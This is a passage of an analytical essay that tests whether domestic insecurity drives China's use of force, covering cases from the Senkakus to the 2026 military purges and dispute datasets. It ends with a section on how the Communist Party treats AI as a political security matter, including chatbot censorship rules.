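Fravel explains this mainly by China's weak claim. China held none of the islands, and it believed (wrongly, as a matter of law) that the purchase strengthened Japan's control. He thinks the approaching congress gave leaders an extra reason to respond harshly, because Japan seemed to be exploiting their divisions. The evidence for this is thin, since he infers it from the timing and quotes no Chinese leader making the connection. In 2002, when the party was also changing leaders, Japan leased three privately owned islands and China sent no patrols. China had fewer capable ships then, so the comparison shows only that a change of leaders does not by itself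 turn such a step into a crisis.

The patrols also continued long after the congress, becoming less frequent only in late 2013. If the government had only wanted to get through a difficult autumn, it could have stopped them in December. Continuing them made more sense as a way to strengthen a weak claim. Fravel thinks the patrols made the dispute more stable because they left China with less to gain from force.

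### When the party allows protest

Between 15 and 18 September 2012, anti-Japanese crowds marched in cities across China, and some vandalized Japanese businesses. The party could have prevented much of this. It had kept earlier protests over the islands small and short. In 2010, people demonstrated only in second-tier cities, after Japan had released the captain.

In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that the party permits nationalist protest when it wants to show a foreign government that it will not back down, and stops protest when it wants room to compromise. In 1999 the party let students besiege the American embassy after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it kept students off the streets and negotiated.

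In her account, the signal works because protest is dangerous for the party. Crowds that gather to denounce Japan may turn on the government, and dispersing them makes leaders look unpatriotic. A foreign government that sees Beijing accept this risk has some reason to believe its threats, whether or not the party's vulnerability to protest caused the dispute.

This explanation fits 2012 better than diversion does. Beijing first objected through diplomatic channels and allowed the large marches only after Japan had completed the purchase. The authorities ended them after 18 September, the anniversary of Japan's 1931 invasion of Manchuria, although the congress was still weeks away and the arguments over the Politburo were unsettled. But the party was not fully in control of its choice. Fravel notes that leaders may fear public anger if they respond weakly to Japan, so the party may have allowed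 the marches partly because stopping them looked worse than letting them happen.

### The Ladakh clash of 2020

In the spring of 2020, Chinese troops moved forward at several points along the disputed border with Ladakh, in northern India. On 15 June the two sides fought in the Galwan Valley with stones and clubs, because earlier agreements discouraged them from using guns. The fight killed 20 Indian soldiers and, by Beijing's later count, four Chinese.

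The outside trigger was more gradual than in 2012. India had been building roads that would let it move troops faster to the line separating the two armies, including one to an airstrip near the Karakoram Pass. In August 2019 it also placed Ladakh under direct rule from Delhi, and Beijing objected because India's map of Ladakh includes Aksai Chin. Fravel's theory of a weakening claim predicts that China would resist steps like these.

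At home, the party had just been through the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. The economy shrank by 6.8% in the first quarter of 2020, and many people were furious about the death of Li Wenliang, a doctor whom police had reprimanded for warning colleagues about the virus. But by May China had largely contained the outbreak, while India's was growing. Chinese leaders may have thought, as they did in 1962, that India was exploiting their troubles, or they may have been taking advantage of India's outbreak.

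China's leaders did not use the clash to rally the public, and they said nothing about Chinese deaths for eight months. Heath reads this silence as a sign that the party fears the public's reaction to casualties, and notes that China tried to lower tensions afterwards. Insecurity could still have been a reason for moving the troops forward, but any leader who ordered the advance to impress the public would have wanted people to hear about it.

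### Drills around Taiwan since 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China responded with live-fire exercises around the island that rehearsed a blockade. Xi was two months from a party congress that would give him a third term. Lockdowns had angered many people, the property market was in deep trouble, and youth unemployment was about 20 percent.

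Open unrest came later, in November 2022, when protesters in several cities denounced Xi and the party over the lockdowns, and Beijing eased the restrictions. It did not hold its next named exercise around Taiwan until April 2023, after Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Pelosi's successor in California. It held another after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in May 2024. Chinese leaders may choose the scale of a drill partly with their own public in mind, but events in Taipei and Washington predict when drills happen better than events in China do.

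The pressure between these exercises is harder to tie to any trigger. After Pelosi's visit, Chinese aircraft began crossing the midline of the Strait almost daily. Analysts quoted in CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (July 2026) saw an effort to make a wider range of military operations routine.

China's latest large operation had no name. In early November 2026 China gathered more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region, a senior Taiwanese security official said in AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The official said the deployment was larger than Justice Mission 2025, the last named exercise, and included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, thinks it was probably several overlapping operations and not one coordinated exercise. China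 also usually trains at that time of year, when the weather is calmer.

Beijing reduced its military flights near Taiwan for diplomacy. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell 2026) records 49 Chinese aircraft near the island on 2 November, the most on any day that year, but an average of only four a day around the Asia-Pacific summit that Xi hosted in Shenzhen. There were none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. China had fired missiles before Taiwan's 1996 presidential election, and seems to have learned from the result.

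In 2026 Xi was also removing his most senior generals, so the monthly count of flights allows a rough check on whether turmoil in the leadership leads to more pressure on Taiwan. The defence ministry announced the investigation of the top general, Zhang Youxia, on 24 January. Flights fell from 270 that month to 190 in February and 173 in March. They rose from 173 in August to 255 in September, when the party expelled him. The count shows no consistent response to the purge, although holidays, weather and training schedules also affect it.

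### Elite threats and the stock market

The political scientist Erin Baggott Carter makes the most specific argument that insecurity makes China aggressive. In her Brookings paper *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy*, she argues that Xi made enemies among the elite by purging officials and preparing to rule for life, and that he will provoke diversionary disputes abroad to protect himself from a plot by these enemies. In her account, a quarrel with the United States stirs nationalism and makes Xi more popular, and rivals hesitate to overthrow a popular leader because the public might turn on them.

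Since nobody can observe plots directly, she uses the Shanghai stock market to measure elite discontent. In the 1990s the party put loyal supporters in charge of state firms that were about to sell shares, and these supporters could buy shares cheaply before the sale. Only 9% of households owned shares in 2011, so a fall in the market hurt the elite far more than the public. She then coded more than 3,000 interactions between China and the United States from 1990 to 2010, day by day, and controlled for factors such as growth, unemployment and recent conflict.

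When the market fell by 5 to 15%, China was twice as likely to start a dispute with the United States. Falls of that size occurred in three months out of twelve. At such times, the *People's Daily* also wrote more warmly about the party's relations with the masses. The next month, China quadrupled its diplomacy with Washington, nearly all of it in private. She estimates that diversion may account for as much as 40% of the conflict China started with the United States.

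That estimate looks too high. If China starts one dispute in each of nine ordinary months and two in each of the three months when the market falls, it starts fifteen disputes a year, six of them (40%) in the bad months. But three of those six would have happened anyway, so the falls account for only three of the fifteen, or 20%. Her full model may support a larger share than this doubling of risk in a quarter of all months does.

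Her example from 2010 shows how mild these disputes could be. The market lost a third of its value between January and July, and Chinese officials lectured their American counterparts about the South China Sea. The US ambassador predicted that China would "stomp around and carry a small stick". When the market steadied in July, Beijing became friendlier. Yet its confrontation with Japan over the fishing captain began two months later, when, judging by the market, the elite had less to complain about.

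The data also end two years before Xi took power. Fravel offers a later case, the crash of 2015 and 2016, when the Shanghai index fell by almost 45% without any diversionary conflict. The two findings are compatible because he looks for the use of force, while she counts disputes of every kind. Her result is therefore mainly about diplomatic quarrels and does little to explain why China would use its army.

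She suggests several signs that could help Washington recognize diversion. The elite must be in serious conflict, Chinese citizens must be able to see the aggression, and the aggression should stop once the trouble at home has passed. The Senkaku patrols and the flights that continued after August 2022 fail the last test. Beijing hid its casualties in Ladakh and never announced the drills of November 2026. By her criteria, most of what China has done since 2012 looks more like an attempt to change the regional balance than diversion.

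A survey experiment also raises doubts about the role of ordinary Chinese people in theories of diversion. In *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, Alkon and Logan (2025) showed respondents in China material about the coronavirus or an economic slowdown, then asked about foreign policy. Across hundreds of variations of the analysis, they found no sign that conditions at home changed what people wanted abroad. This suggests that discontent in China will not by itself create public demand for a fight, but it does not directly contradict Baggott Carter, whose theory requires only that foreign disputes make leaders more popular.

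### The argument from a slowing economy

In *Danger Zone* (2022), the historian Hal Brands and the political scientist Michael Beckley argue more broadly that the most dangerous powers are those that have risen quickly and then begin to stall while rivals close in, as they believe Germany did before 1914 and Japan before 1941. China's growth is slowing and its population is ageing. Brands and Beckley expect the party's leaders to turn to nationalism, repression and expansion because prosperity will no longer justify their rule so easily, and to take what they can before their chances get worse.

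This combines two motives. The fear of losing legitimacy is regime insecurity, while the fear that the chance to act is passing is a motive for preventive war that any Chinese government with the same prospects would have. Both would lead us to expect a Chinese attack on Taiwan during a long slump, so we could not tell from the attack alone which mattered.

Heath thinks a weaker China would be more cautious. He argues that people who worry about a desperate Xi confuse Xi's power over other leaders with the strength of the state. A large war requires a public willing to accept casualties, taxes and conscription, and the party cannot demand as much sacrifice as Mao could. Defeat could also end the party's rule. He expects Beijing to rely on economic pressure, propaganda and military drills. He thinks it might choose a blockade or punitive strikes as a last resort if it felt compelled to attack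 Taiwan. His forecast matches events through 2026 fairly well, but Brands and Beckley's theory covers the whole decade, and they could still be right about the remaining years.

In *China's Potential Lessons from Ukraine for Conflict over Taiwan*, Fravel (2023) also describes an opportunity that China might lose, but because of other governments' actions rather than its own growth rate. Beijing would consider a major war if it concluded that peaceful unification had become impossible, for instance because the United States stationed troops permanently on the island or gave it a formal defence commitment. Fravel did not think China's leaders believed this in 2023. Russia's failures in Ukraine had also made an invasion look harder and more damaging for China. By his theory, a slump at home would matter most if it coincided with a foreign move that seemed to rule out peaceful unification.

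### The purge of the high command

Xi's removal of his generals is the clearest sign of insecurity at the top since Bo Xilai's fall. Zhang Youxia was vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and many had considered him Xi's confidant. He and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, lost their seats on the state's version of the commission in August 2026, and the Politburo approved their expulsion from the party on 21 September. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reports that they were accused of disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty. According to CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Xi has purged six current or former members of the commission since 2023. A military court has given two former defence ministers suspended death sentences for bribery.

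The word "disloyalty" does not prove that Xi feared a coup. By some accounts in Deccan Herald's *How China's leader lost faith in his generals*, Xi and Zhang finally fell out because Zhang objected to Xi's wish to promote the general running the clean-up to a position that would rival Zhang's. That would be a dispute over who controls appointments. Wuthnow examined the purged officers' careers in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* and found more support for the simpler explanation that Xi was cleaning up the parts of the army most prone to corruption so that it would be ready to fight by 2027.

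A leader who purges officers for stealing money meant for missiles may be preparing for war, while one who purges them because he doubts their obedience has reason to avoid it. The motive could differ from one purge to another.

### Loyal generals and competent generals

In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Yale political scientist Daniel Mattingly (2022) measures how Chinese leaders choose between loyalty and skill in military officers. Loyal officers protect a leader from rivals and protesters, while experienced ones protect the country from foreign armies, and a leader cannot always find both qualities in the same person. Mattingly collected career data on 1,231 officers and concentrated on 674 who held senior posts between 1978 and 2019. He counted an officer as tied to a leader if both had held posts in the same military region at the same time, as Xi and several generals had in Fujian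 and Zhejiang.

A tie to a paramount leader raised an officer's chance of a seat on the Central Committee by about 19 percentage points, nearly doubling it. Combat experience raised it by 31 points. With controls for age, background and decade, the increases fell to 15 and 24 points. Leaders therefore rewarded both in normal times.

The balance between generals with ties to a leader and generals with combat experience changed with the kind of threat leaders faced. The share of generals on the Central Committee with ties to a leader rose from 21% to 39% around the protests and elite splits of 1987 to 1989 and the Bo Xilai affair of 2012. The share with combat experience rose from 6% to 23% after the Taiwan crises of the late 1990s. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced the main results from a later version of Mattingly's data.

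The check shows that the calculations are sound, but there are only two periods of domestic threat, and 2012 was also the year Xi became leader and began promoting people he knew. Even so, the pattern suggests that he will choose loyalty if he fears the elite more than he fears the United States.

Recent events make loyalty harder to define. Zhang had a combat record and was close to Xi, but neither protected him. War on the Rocks describes how his regiment held off six enemy regiments during the border fighting with Vietnam, with artillery support that his personal connections helped him obtain. If long acquaintance no longer reassures Xi, he may look for officers with no following of their own, and few of the remaining candidates have fought in a war.

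### Readiness and advice

An army without experienced commanders is less able to carry out a large invasion. Wuthnow thinks the purges have probably set back the preparations they were meant to speed up, because key posts are empty or filled by less experienced people. GZERO Media (2026) expects the vacancies on the commission to last until the party congress of October 2027. A RAND paper (2025) goes further, arguing that China built its army mainly to keep the party in power and that armies designed to prevent coups tend to fight badly.

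The deployment of November 2026 still went ahead, six weeks after Zhang's expulsion, which fits Saunders's forecast about operations smaller than an invasion. Patrols and drills follow established routines, and officers who want to look loyal have good reason to carry them out energetically.

The purges may also change what Xi hears. Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* predicts that frightened officers will censor themselves and distrust one another, and UnHerd predicts that fewer people will object once Xi's circle has made a decision. Nobody outside that circle knows whether Zhang ever advised caution over Taiwan, so his removal may not have silenced an opponent of war. But even officers who don't oppose a war can give useful warnings about readiness. In January 1979, one general's report on how badly prepared the troops were led Deng to postpone the invasion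 of Vietnam by a month. An officer giving a similar warning today would have to tell Xi that the army is not ready despite his years of efforts to clean it up.

This risk partly offsets the caution that a weakened army should produce, because Xi will hold back only if he knows the army is weak. Mattingly cites work by Tyler Jost suggesting that leaders caught up in party struggles are more likely to miscalculate, because they divide their foreign policy agencies to protect themselves. Such a miscalculation could begin with a blockade drill or a closer pass at an American ship, which Xi might approve because nobody had told him how Washington was likely to respond.

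## What the cases and the dispute data show together

In each of the main cases since 1950, China used force after a foreign government did something that Chinese leaders saw as a threat or a challenge. Trouble at home varied much more, from a famine before the 1962 war to very little in 1954. The table compares the cases. In several of them, the evidence only slightly favors the explanation in the last column over the next best one.

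| Case | Threat at home | Outside trigger | Response | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | New regime, not yet secure | US advance towards the Yalu | War | Danger to the border, plus Mao's revolutionary aims |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954 | Little | Planned US treaty with Taiwan | Shelling | Weakening claim |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Little so far | US build-up on Taiwan | Shelling | Weakening claim; mobilization may have affected the timing |
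| Border settlements, 1960–63 | Tibetan revolt, famine, flight from Xinjiang | Open border disputes | Concessions | Concessions in return for help, clearest over Tibet |
| India, 1962 | The same, with the famine easing | Indian posts and refusal to bargain | War | Weakening claim, perhaps with resolve from weakness |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | Disorder of the Cultural Revolution, by then easing | Soviet build-up and patrols | Ambush | Weakening claim |
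| Vietnam, 1979 | Leadership contest, mostly settled | Soviet treaty, invasion of Cambodia | War | Rivalry with Moscow |
| Border settlements, 1991–2002 | Tiananmen, then unrest in Xinjiang | Soviet concession, then new neighbours | Concessions | Concessions in return for help, clearest in Central Asia |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Succession, student anger | Lee's US visit, Taiwan's elections | Missile tests | Weakening claim, in a dispute central to the party's legitimacy |
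| Senkakus, 2012 | Bo Xilai affair, succession | Japan's purchase | Patrols | Weakening claim |
| Ladakh, 2020 | Pandemic and slump | Indian roads, Ladakh's new status | Troop advance, brawl | Weakening claim, tentatively |
| Taiwan drills since 2022 | Anger over lockdowns, purges | Visits and speeches | Exercises | Pressure on Taipei and Washington |

China made its large concessions when it faced serious trouble at home, while it used force both with and without such trouble. But China has so many disputes that it is nearly always quarrelling with someone, so it is easy to find an outside trigger for its use of force afterwards.

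### Counting disputes instead of wars

A list of wars cannot show what makes war more likely, because it leaves out the disputes that ended peacefully. Johnston (1998), in *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992*, made this objection to Gerald Segal's study of nine cases in which China used force. He instead used the Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of conflicts between states. Its dataset covers more than 2,000 militarized disputes since 1816. Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) define these as cases where one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another.

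Johnston also measured how violent each dispute became. He multiplied a code for the type of action, from 1 to 21, by a level of hostility from 1 to 5. A threat to impose a blockade scores 4 and a full war scores 105. China's scores were above average, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

To test for diversion, he took counts of protest from the *World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators*, which end in 1982. He compared unrest in one year with China's disputes in the next, because leaders who wanted a distraction would act after unrest began. The measures of unrest accounted for almost 30% of the variation in disputes, and each was statistically significant. This relationship is substantial but is not by itself evidence of diversion, because it could also appear if unrest made China less confrontational abroad. Fravel cites this part of the study to support his own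 case against diversion.

Johnston counted every dispute involving China, whoever started it. If neighbours started disputes while China was in turmoil, the count would rise even if Beijing had not decided to provoke a conflict. He warned against treating the number of disputes as a measure of aggression.

The figures for the early 1990s fit the idea that insecurity can make China more cautious. China had been the most dispute-prone major power after the United States, but soon after Tiananmen, when the party felt unusually insecure, its average number of disputes per year fell to the lowest of any major power. Johnston gave the drop little weight because it rested on only three disputes.

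### Six disputes out of twenty-three

Fravel's *Power Shifts and Escalation* compares all 23 of China's territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005. To exclude skirmishes that local commanders might have started, he generally counted only operations involving at least a battalion or its naval equivalent. China used force sixteen times, in six of the disputes: five times over Taiwan, four against India, three against Vietnam on land, twice in the Spratlys, and once each against the Soviet Union and in the Paracels.

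On land, China fought only neighbours strong enough to challenge its hold on disputed territory. Elsewhere it used force where it held little or none of what it claimed. Through force it gained less than 3% of all the territory it had contested.

The South China Sea is useful evidence for Fravel because the rival claimants' gains there are easy to count. The Philippines occupied five features in the Spratlys in 1970 and 1971, and South Vietnam took six in 1973, as interest in offshore oil grew. China had no base in the Spratlys, but it could reach the Paracels further north. In January 1974, after a South Vietnamese patrol had evicted Chinese fishermen, the two navies fought and China took the rest of the Paracels. Between 1980 and 1988, Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines occupied another fifteen features in the Spratlys. China had a more capable navy by then, and in early 1988 it seized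 six features there and fought Vietnam over one of them.

These cases also show that a weakening claim is not enough to make China use force. In 1959 South Vietnam evicted Chinese fishermen from several of the Paracels, and China did nothing because its navy was too weak. The theory therefore has to include the means to respond as well as the loss. It is also harder to establish whether leaders felt they were losing in years without a clash, because historians have looked for leaders' reasons in the years when clashes occurred.

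Fravel rejects several other explanations. China did not become more belligerent over Taiwan while the United States was fighting in Iraq after 2003, as it might have if it simply took advantage of distracted opponents. It made concessions to Burma and Kazakhstan, though it should have taken land from them if military superiority made it aggressive. It also compromised with many neighbours in the early 1960s, which a government trying to look tough in all its disputes would not have done. Fravel accepts, however, that rivalry with Vietnam and its Soviet ally explains the hilltop battles of the 1980s, which do not fit his theory.

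The only domestic explanation he accepts is mobilization, as a reason for the timing in 1958. The dates broadly support his view that unrest is not a separate reason to fight. By a rough count, about half of the sixteen uses of force came when the party faced no serious unrest, including the seizures of the Indian post in 1986 and the Spratly reefs in 1988.

In *Continuity and Change*, an E-International Relations summary of his research on the South China Sea, Andrew Chubb disagrees with Fravel about whether China was exploiting an opening or stopping a loss. Chubb finds that the surges of Chinese activity there beginning in 1973, 1987 and 1992 were largely responses to favourable conditions abroad. He traces another change, in 2007, to decisions in the late 1990s to build long-range fleets for maritime law enforcement. Chinese internet users showed no growing interest in the area until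 mid-2009, so public nationalism is unlikely to have caused the 2007 change. Neither his explanation nor Fravel's relies on unrest at home.

Fravel's count leaves out Korea and the 1979 war with Vietnam because neither was mainly about disputed land. His result therefore provides little evidence about two of China's largest wars.

### Consumer confidence and the Indian border

The most detailed newer test, *Understanding the timing of Chinese border incursions into India* (Greene, Tornquist and colleagues, 2021), covers much smaller events. It records whether independent media reported a Chinese incursion in each month from 2005 to 2019. About 30% of months had a reported incursion. The paper estimates how 18 factors, including protests, construction at the border and relations with other countries, changed the chance of an incursion one to six months later.

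Incursions were more likely after Chinese consumers became gloomier about the economy. In the published table, the effect is statistically significant two to five months after confidence falls and largest at three months, although the text lists different months as significant. If confidence fell by 2.6 points, a typical swing in this period, and nothing else changed, the estimate implies that a 30% chance of an incursion would rise to about 44%.

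The paper interprets this as support for diversion, and it looks that way. But violent anti-government protests in China had no detectable effect on incursions at any interval, even though protests threaten the party more directly than low consumer confidence does. Incursions also became more likely after closer cooperation between India and the United States. Leaders might react this way if they thought outsiders were taking advantage of a weak economy.

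Small patrols in remote mountains are also a poor way to rally the public. V. S. Subrahmanian, who co-wrote the study, gives a more strategic explanation in Northwestern Engineering's *Chinese Incursions into India Are Increasing, Strategically Planned* (2022). He says China takes small pieces of land that add up over time, while staying below the point at which India would counter-attack.

Greene and colleagues also found more incursions early in a Chinese leader's tenure. But China changed leaders only once in those years, so the result may reflect something particular to Xi's first years in office. The study included 114 estimates, of which about eleven would pass its loosest test of significance by chance alone. The result for consumer confidence is more robust than most because it is significant at four of the six intervals, but those intervals overlap, so they are not independent tests.

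Other tests of diversion have also produced conflicting results. Baggott Carter found more disputes with the United States when the stock market fell, while Alkon and Logan found that trouble at home did not change what Chinese people wanted from foreign policy. None of these studies is about decisions to start a war.

### Unrest without war

If Chinese leaders often used wars as a distraction, we would expect them to have done so in 1967, 1976, 1989, 2015 and late 2022, which were some of their best opportunities. They started no war or major crisis on four of these five occasions.

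The exception is 1967, when China was involved in conflicts abroad while factions fought each other across the country. Fravel counts the clash with India at Nathu La that September among China's uses of force, though he calls his conclusions about it tentative because sources are scarce. Chinese troop numbers in North Vietnam also peaked that year. Fravel argues in *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* that this deployment was not diversionary, because China had backed Hanoi since 1950 and was responding to American escalation.

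The other four are clearer. Fravel's list has no territorial clash in 1976, the year Mao died and the Gang of Four were arrested. After the killings of 1989, Deng told colleagues to be "calm, calm, and more calm". Between 1990 and 1992, China normalized relations with Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam. During the 2015 stock market crash, the government concentrated on propping up share prices and controlling capital flows. In November 2022, the protests against lockdowns lasted only a few days, partly because police used phone location data to find participants.

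The famine years are harder to classify because China was offering its neighbours settlements while moving troops into empty land in Aksai Chin, which Fravel counts as a use of force.

China stayed at peace during four episodes of severe unrest, which is enough to rule out a strong version of the theory. If severe unrest gave China an even chance of starting a war, it would stay at peace through all four only about 6% of the time. But four cases are too few to distinguish a weaker version from no effect at all. If unrest doubled the yearly risk of war from 5% to 10%, China would get through four such years without a war about 66% of the time, compared with 81% if unrest made no difference.

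Fravel uses the term "diversionary peace" for the opposite pattern, in which leaders under threat at home seek cooperation abroad. He gives a few examples from other countries, such as Iraq's 1975 compromise with Iran, which helped Iraq crush a Kurdish rebellion. These examples make the mechanism more plausible, but he offers them as cases for further research.

### Control at home and sensitivity abroad

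Fravel wrote his 2023 essay as China's economy was slowing. President Joe Biden had called China's economic troubles a "ticking time bomb" that might lead its leaders to "do bad things". Fravel replied that the party needs to distract the public less than most governments do because it controls society so tightly. It censors the news, tells the media what to cover and watches for organized opposition. It also tolerates some local protests, such as those over land, which can show the central government where officials are governing badly.

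This explanation fits 2022 better than 1967 or 1989. The party's organization had broken down in 1967, and in 1989 the party regained control of Beijing only by sending in the army. Yet it did not start a diversionary war in either year, probably because the army was busy at home in 1967 and Deng wanted foreign trade after 1989.

Fravel also argues that weakness makes leaders quicker to answer a challenge from abroad. Even a party with such firm control can feel weak, because its police and censors can contain protesters without stopping a foreign government from concluding that China is too poor or too divided to respond. Fravel therefore expects that more pressure on China during a slump could make it more aggressive, especially over Taiwan.

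His main historical examples are 1962 and 2012, but the evidence that trouble at home changed the decision is not strong in either case. The results from the Indian border give the idea some further support, if low consumer confidence is a fair sign that leaders felt weak. The idea is more plausible than diversion, but researchers have tested it less.

### When two motives produce the same behaviour

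The Senkaku dispute shows how hard it can be to tell a show of resolve from a diversion. After Japan bought three of the islands in September 2012, China compared the purchase to an atomic bomb, sent patrols, allowed protests and froze high-level relations. Its leaders could have done all of this to distract the public from the Bo Xilai affair, or to show resolve because they thought Japan was exploiting that affair. Jessica Chen Weiss argues that protests can also make threats abroad more credible, so even the angry publicity fits both motives.

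The patrols continued long after the party congress, which counts against diversion. This evidence is not conclusive, because leaders who have stirred up anger at Japan may find it embarrassing to call the ships home. The best evidence would be a record showing what the Standing Committee discussed before it acted and whether it would have dropped the matter if Japan had cancelled the purchase.

The two motives call for different responses from other countries. Foreign governments could prevent a show of resolve by avoiding the provocation, or by convincing Beijing that they were not exploiting its troubles. Reassurance would do much less to stop leaders who wanted a quarrel for its own sake.

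### What Chinese sources leave out

No outsider has such a record for any recent case, and the record is patchy even for Mao's wars. Fravel filled some gaps with interviews, but he promised his interviewees anonymity, so other researchers cannot easily check what they said. He could not establish why China occupied Mischief Reef in the Spratlys in 1994.

The party histories and memoirs that researchers depend on also favour some explanations over others. Chinese military writers call both the 1962 war and the 1974 clash in the Paracels a "counterattack in self-defense". Johnston calls the claim that China invades others only in response to earlier aggression a "political mantra" in most open Chinese writing. An author working under party supervision can safely write that Mao was responding to Indian encroachment, or that foreigners were exploiting China's hardships, but would find it much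 harder to publish evidence that Mao started a war to save his own position. The shortage of evidence for diversion and elite consolidation may therefore partly reflect what the party allows to be published.

The censorship is incomplete, since Li Danhui and Yang Kuisong both gave domestic explanations for the 1969 ambush. Some of the evidence against diversion also comes from China's actions rather than its officials' later accounts. Foreign governments recorded China's offers of talks before the 1962 war, and its withdrawal afterwards was public. Soviet and Indian files can confirm what Chinese diplomats told other governments, but contain much less of what Chinese leaders said to one another about unrest at home.

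## How the party treats AI as a question of political security

Under Xi, the party has published a good deal about what it sees as threats to its rule, and it now counts AI among them.

### From "peaceful evolution" to comprehensive national security

The party has long feared that foreign governments would try to end its rule without a war. In the late 1950s the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, spoke of encouraging peaceful change in communist countries. Bo Yibo, a senior party official, recalled in his memoirs that Mao had colleagues study Dulles's speeches in 1959. Mao warned them of "peaceful evolution", the gradual conversion of a communist state to capitalism through Western ideas and contacts. Deng repeated the warning after Tiananmen. Between 2003 and 2005, crowds overthrew the governments of Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, which borders Xinjiang. Many Chinese officials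 blamed American money for these "colour revolutions" and worried that China might be next.

On 15 April 2014 Xi made these fears part of a much wider doctrine, "comprehensive national security" (official translators prefer "holistic"). The government white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (Foreign Languages Press, 2025) explains the doctrine. It covers twenty domains, including food, finance, the deep sea, AI and data. Political security, the safety of party rule, is its foundation. The white paper lists state power first among China's core national interests, ahead of sovereignty, unity and territory.

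Officials must also stop risks in other domains from becoming political ones. The Chinese text compares this to preventing "cross-infection", an image the English version omits. By this reasoning, a banking crisis or a faulty vaccine could endanger the party.

The political scientist Sheena Greitens argues that the doctrine links internal and external threats because the party expects foreign dangers to work through weaknesses inside China. In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020), she, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici apply this idea to Xinjiang, attributing the mass detention of Uighurs from 2017 partly to official fears about contacts between Uighurs and militant groups in Syria and South-East Asia. The contacts were few, but leaders wanted to act before any threat reached China. In the 1990s similar fears had helped persuade Beijing to concede land to its Central Asian neighbours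 in return for their cooperation. By 2017 the state was much stronger in Xinjiang and responded with repression at home.

The doctrine makes it hard to tell from official texts whether Beijing sees a danger to the party or to the country. In the white paper the government calls the party, the people and the country "an inseparable whole" and predicts that China would fall apart without political security. A leader who believes this has no reason to separate the two dangers. The white paper is also partly propaganda. It claims that the People's Republic has never started a war or conflict, which the 1969 ambush contradicts.

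Officials' actions on AI are more informative. They seem to worry that AI will loosen their control of information at home, that foreigners will use it against the party, and that it will make China's rivals richer and better armed. Any government in Beijing would share the last worry.

### What chatbots may tell people

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and require it to reflect "core socialist values". Guidance issued in February 2024 told companies how to comply. According to Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), which draws on reports in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, companies had to collect thousands of sensitive keywords and questions on subjects such as "inciting the subversion of state power". They also had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gave safe answers, and submit 5,000 to 10,000 that it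 would refuse to answer. About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the party.

In November 2025 Beijing formalized rules requiring companies to filter politically sensitive material out of chatbots' training data and requiring chatbots to pass an ideological test before release, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*.

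The rules seem to work. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots that used questions in Chinese from accounts set to New York. When the questions touched on the legitimacy of one-party rule or the current leaders, the chatbots repeated official language word for word. So the controls apply even to users who appear to be outside China.

The thousands of questions about ideology are the best evidence that the party connects AI with its own survival, because a government worried only about fraud or faulty medical advice would not need them. Some of the other figures are weaker evidence. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, but that included anything they considered illegal or harmful, and much of it may have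 had nothing to do with politics.

Semafor also reports that some officials are reluctant to regulate too heavily, in case China falls into the second tier of AI powers. Beijing blocked Western chatbots but let Chinese companies offer their own under supervision, which suggests that it considers the danger real but manageable. Leaders who thought chatbots might soon bring down the party would probably have kept them from the public, even if that hurt the industry.

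AI also helps the party control people. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, documents how the authorities use language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. In November 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on controlling the internet. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the official summary as *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). CSET concludes from the summary that the party still worries about its hold on online discussion, but that Xi seems to see AI more as a help than a threat.

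That judgement is about AI the party can supervise, which might be harder with more capable systems. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark thinks smarter-than-human AI could weaken the party's hold on power even if China built it first, according to OODA Loop's *China’s AI balancing act*.

### AI in foreign hands

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that the chatbot's success made China anxious about losing ground to the United States and about ideological and regime security. The government responded by regulating generative AI to preserve stability at home, while trying to advance China's own technology. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, which worried Washington. Zeng describes this as a security dilemma, in which each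 side treats the other's progress as a threat and responds in ways that alarm the other.

Zeng's account shows that a foreign AI product can alarm Beijing on both grounds at once. But ChatGPT was unusual because it could talk in Chinese with anyone who got access. An American system for designing weapons or chips would not raise the same ideological problem.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has issued several warnings about AI on its WeChat account. In July 2025 it cautioned that malicious users could turn AI into a "hidden weapon" by fabricating disinformation, stealing data and stirring up ideological confrontation (Global Times, *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused*, 2025). In August it warned that false information, invented stories and "biased viewpoints" in the data companies use to train models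 could endanger national security (Zou, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, 2025).

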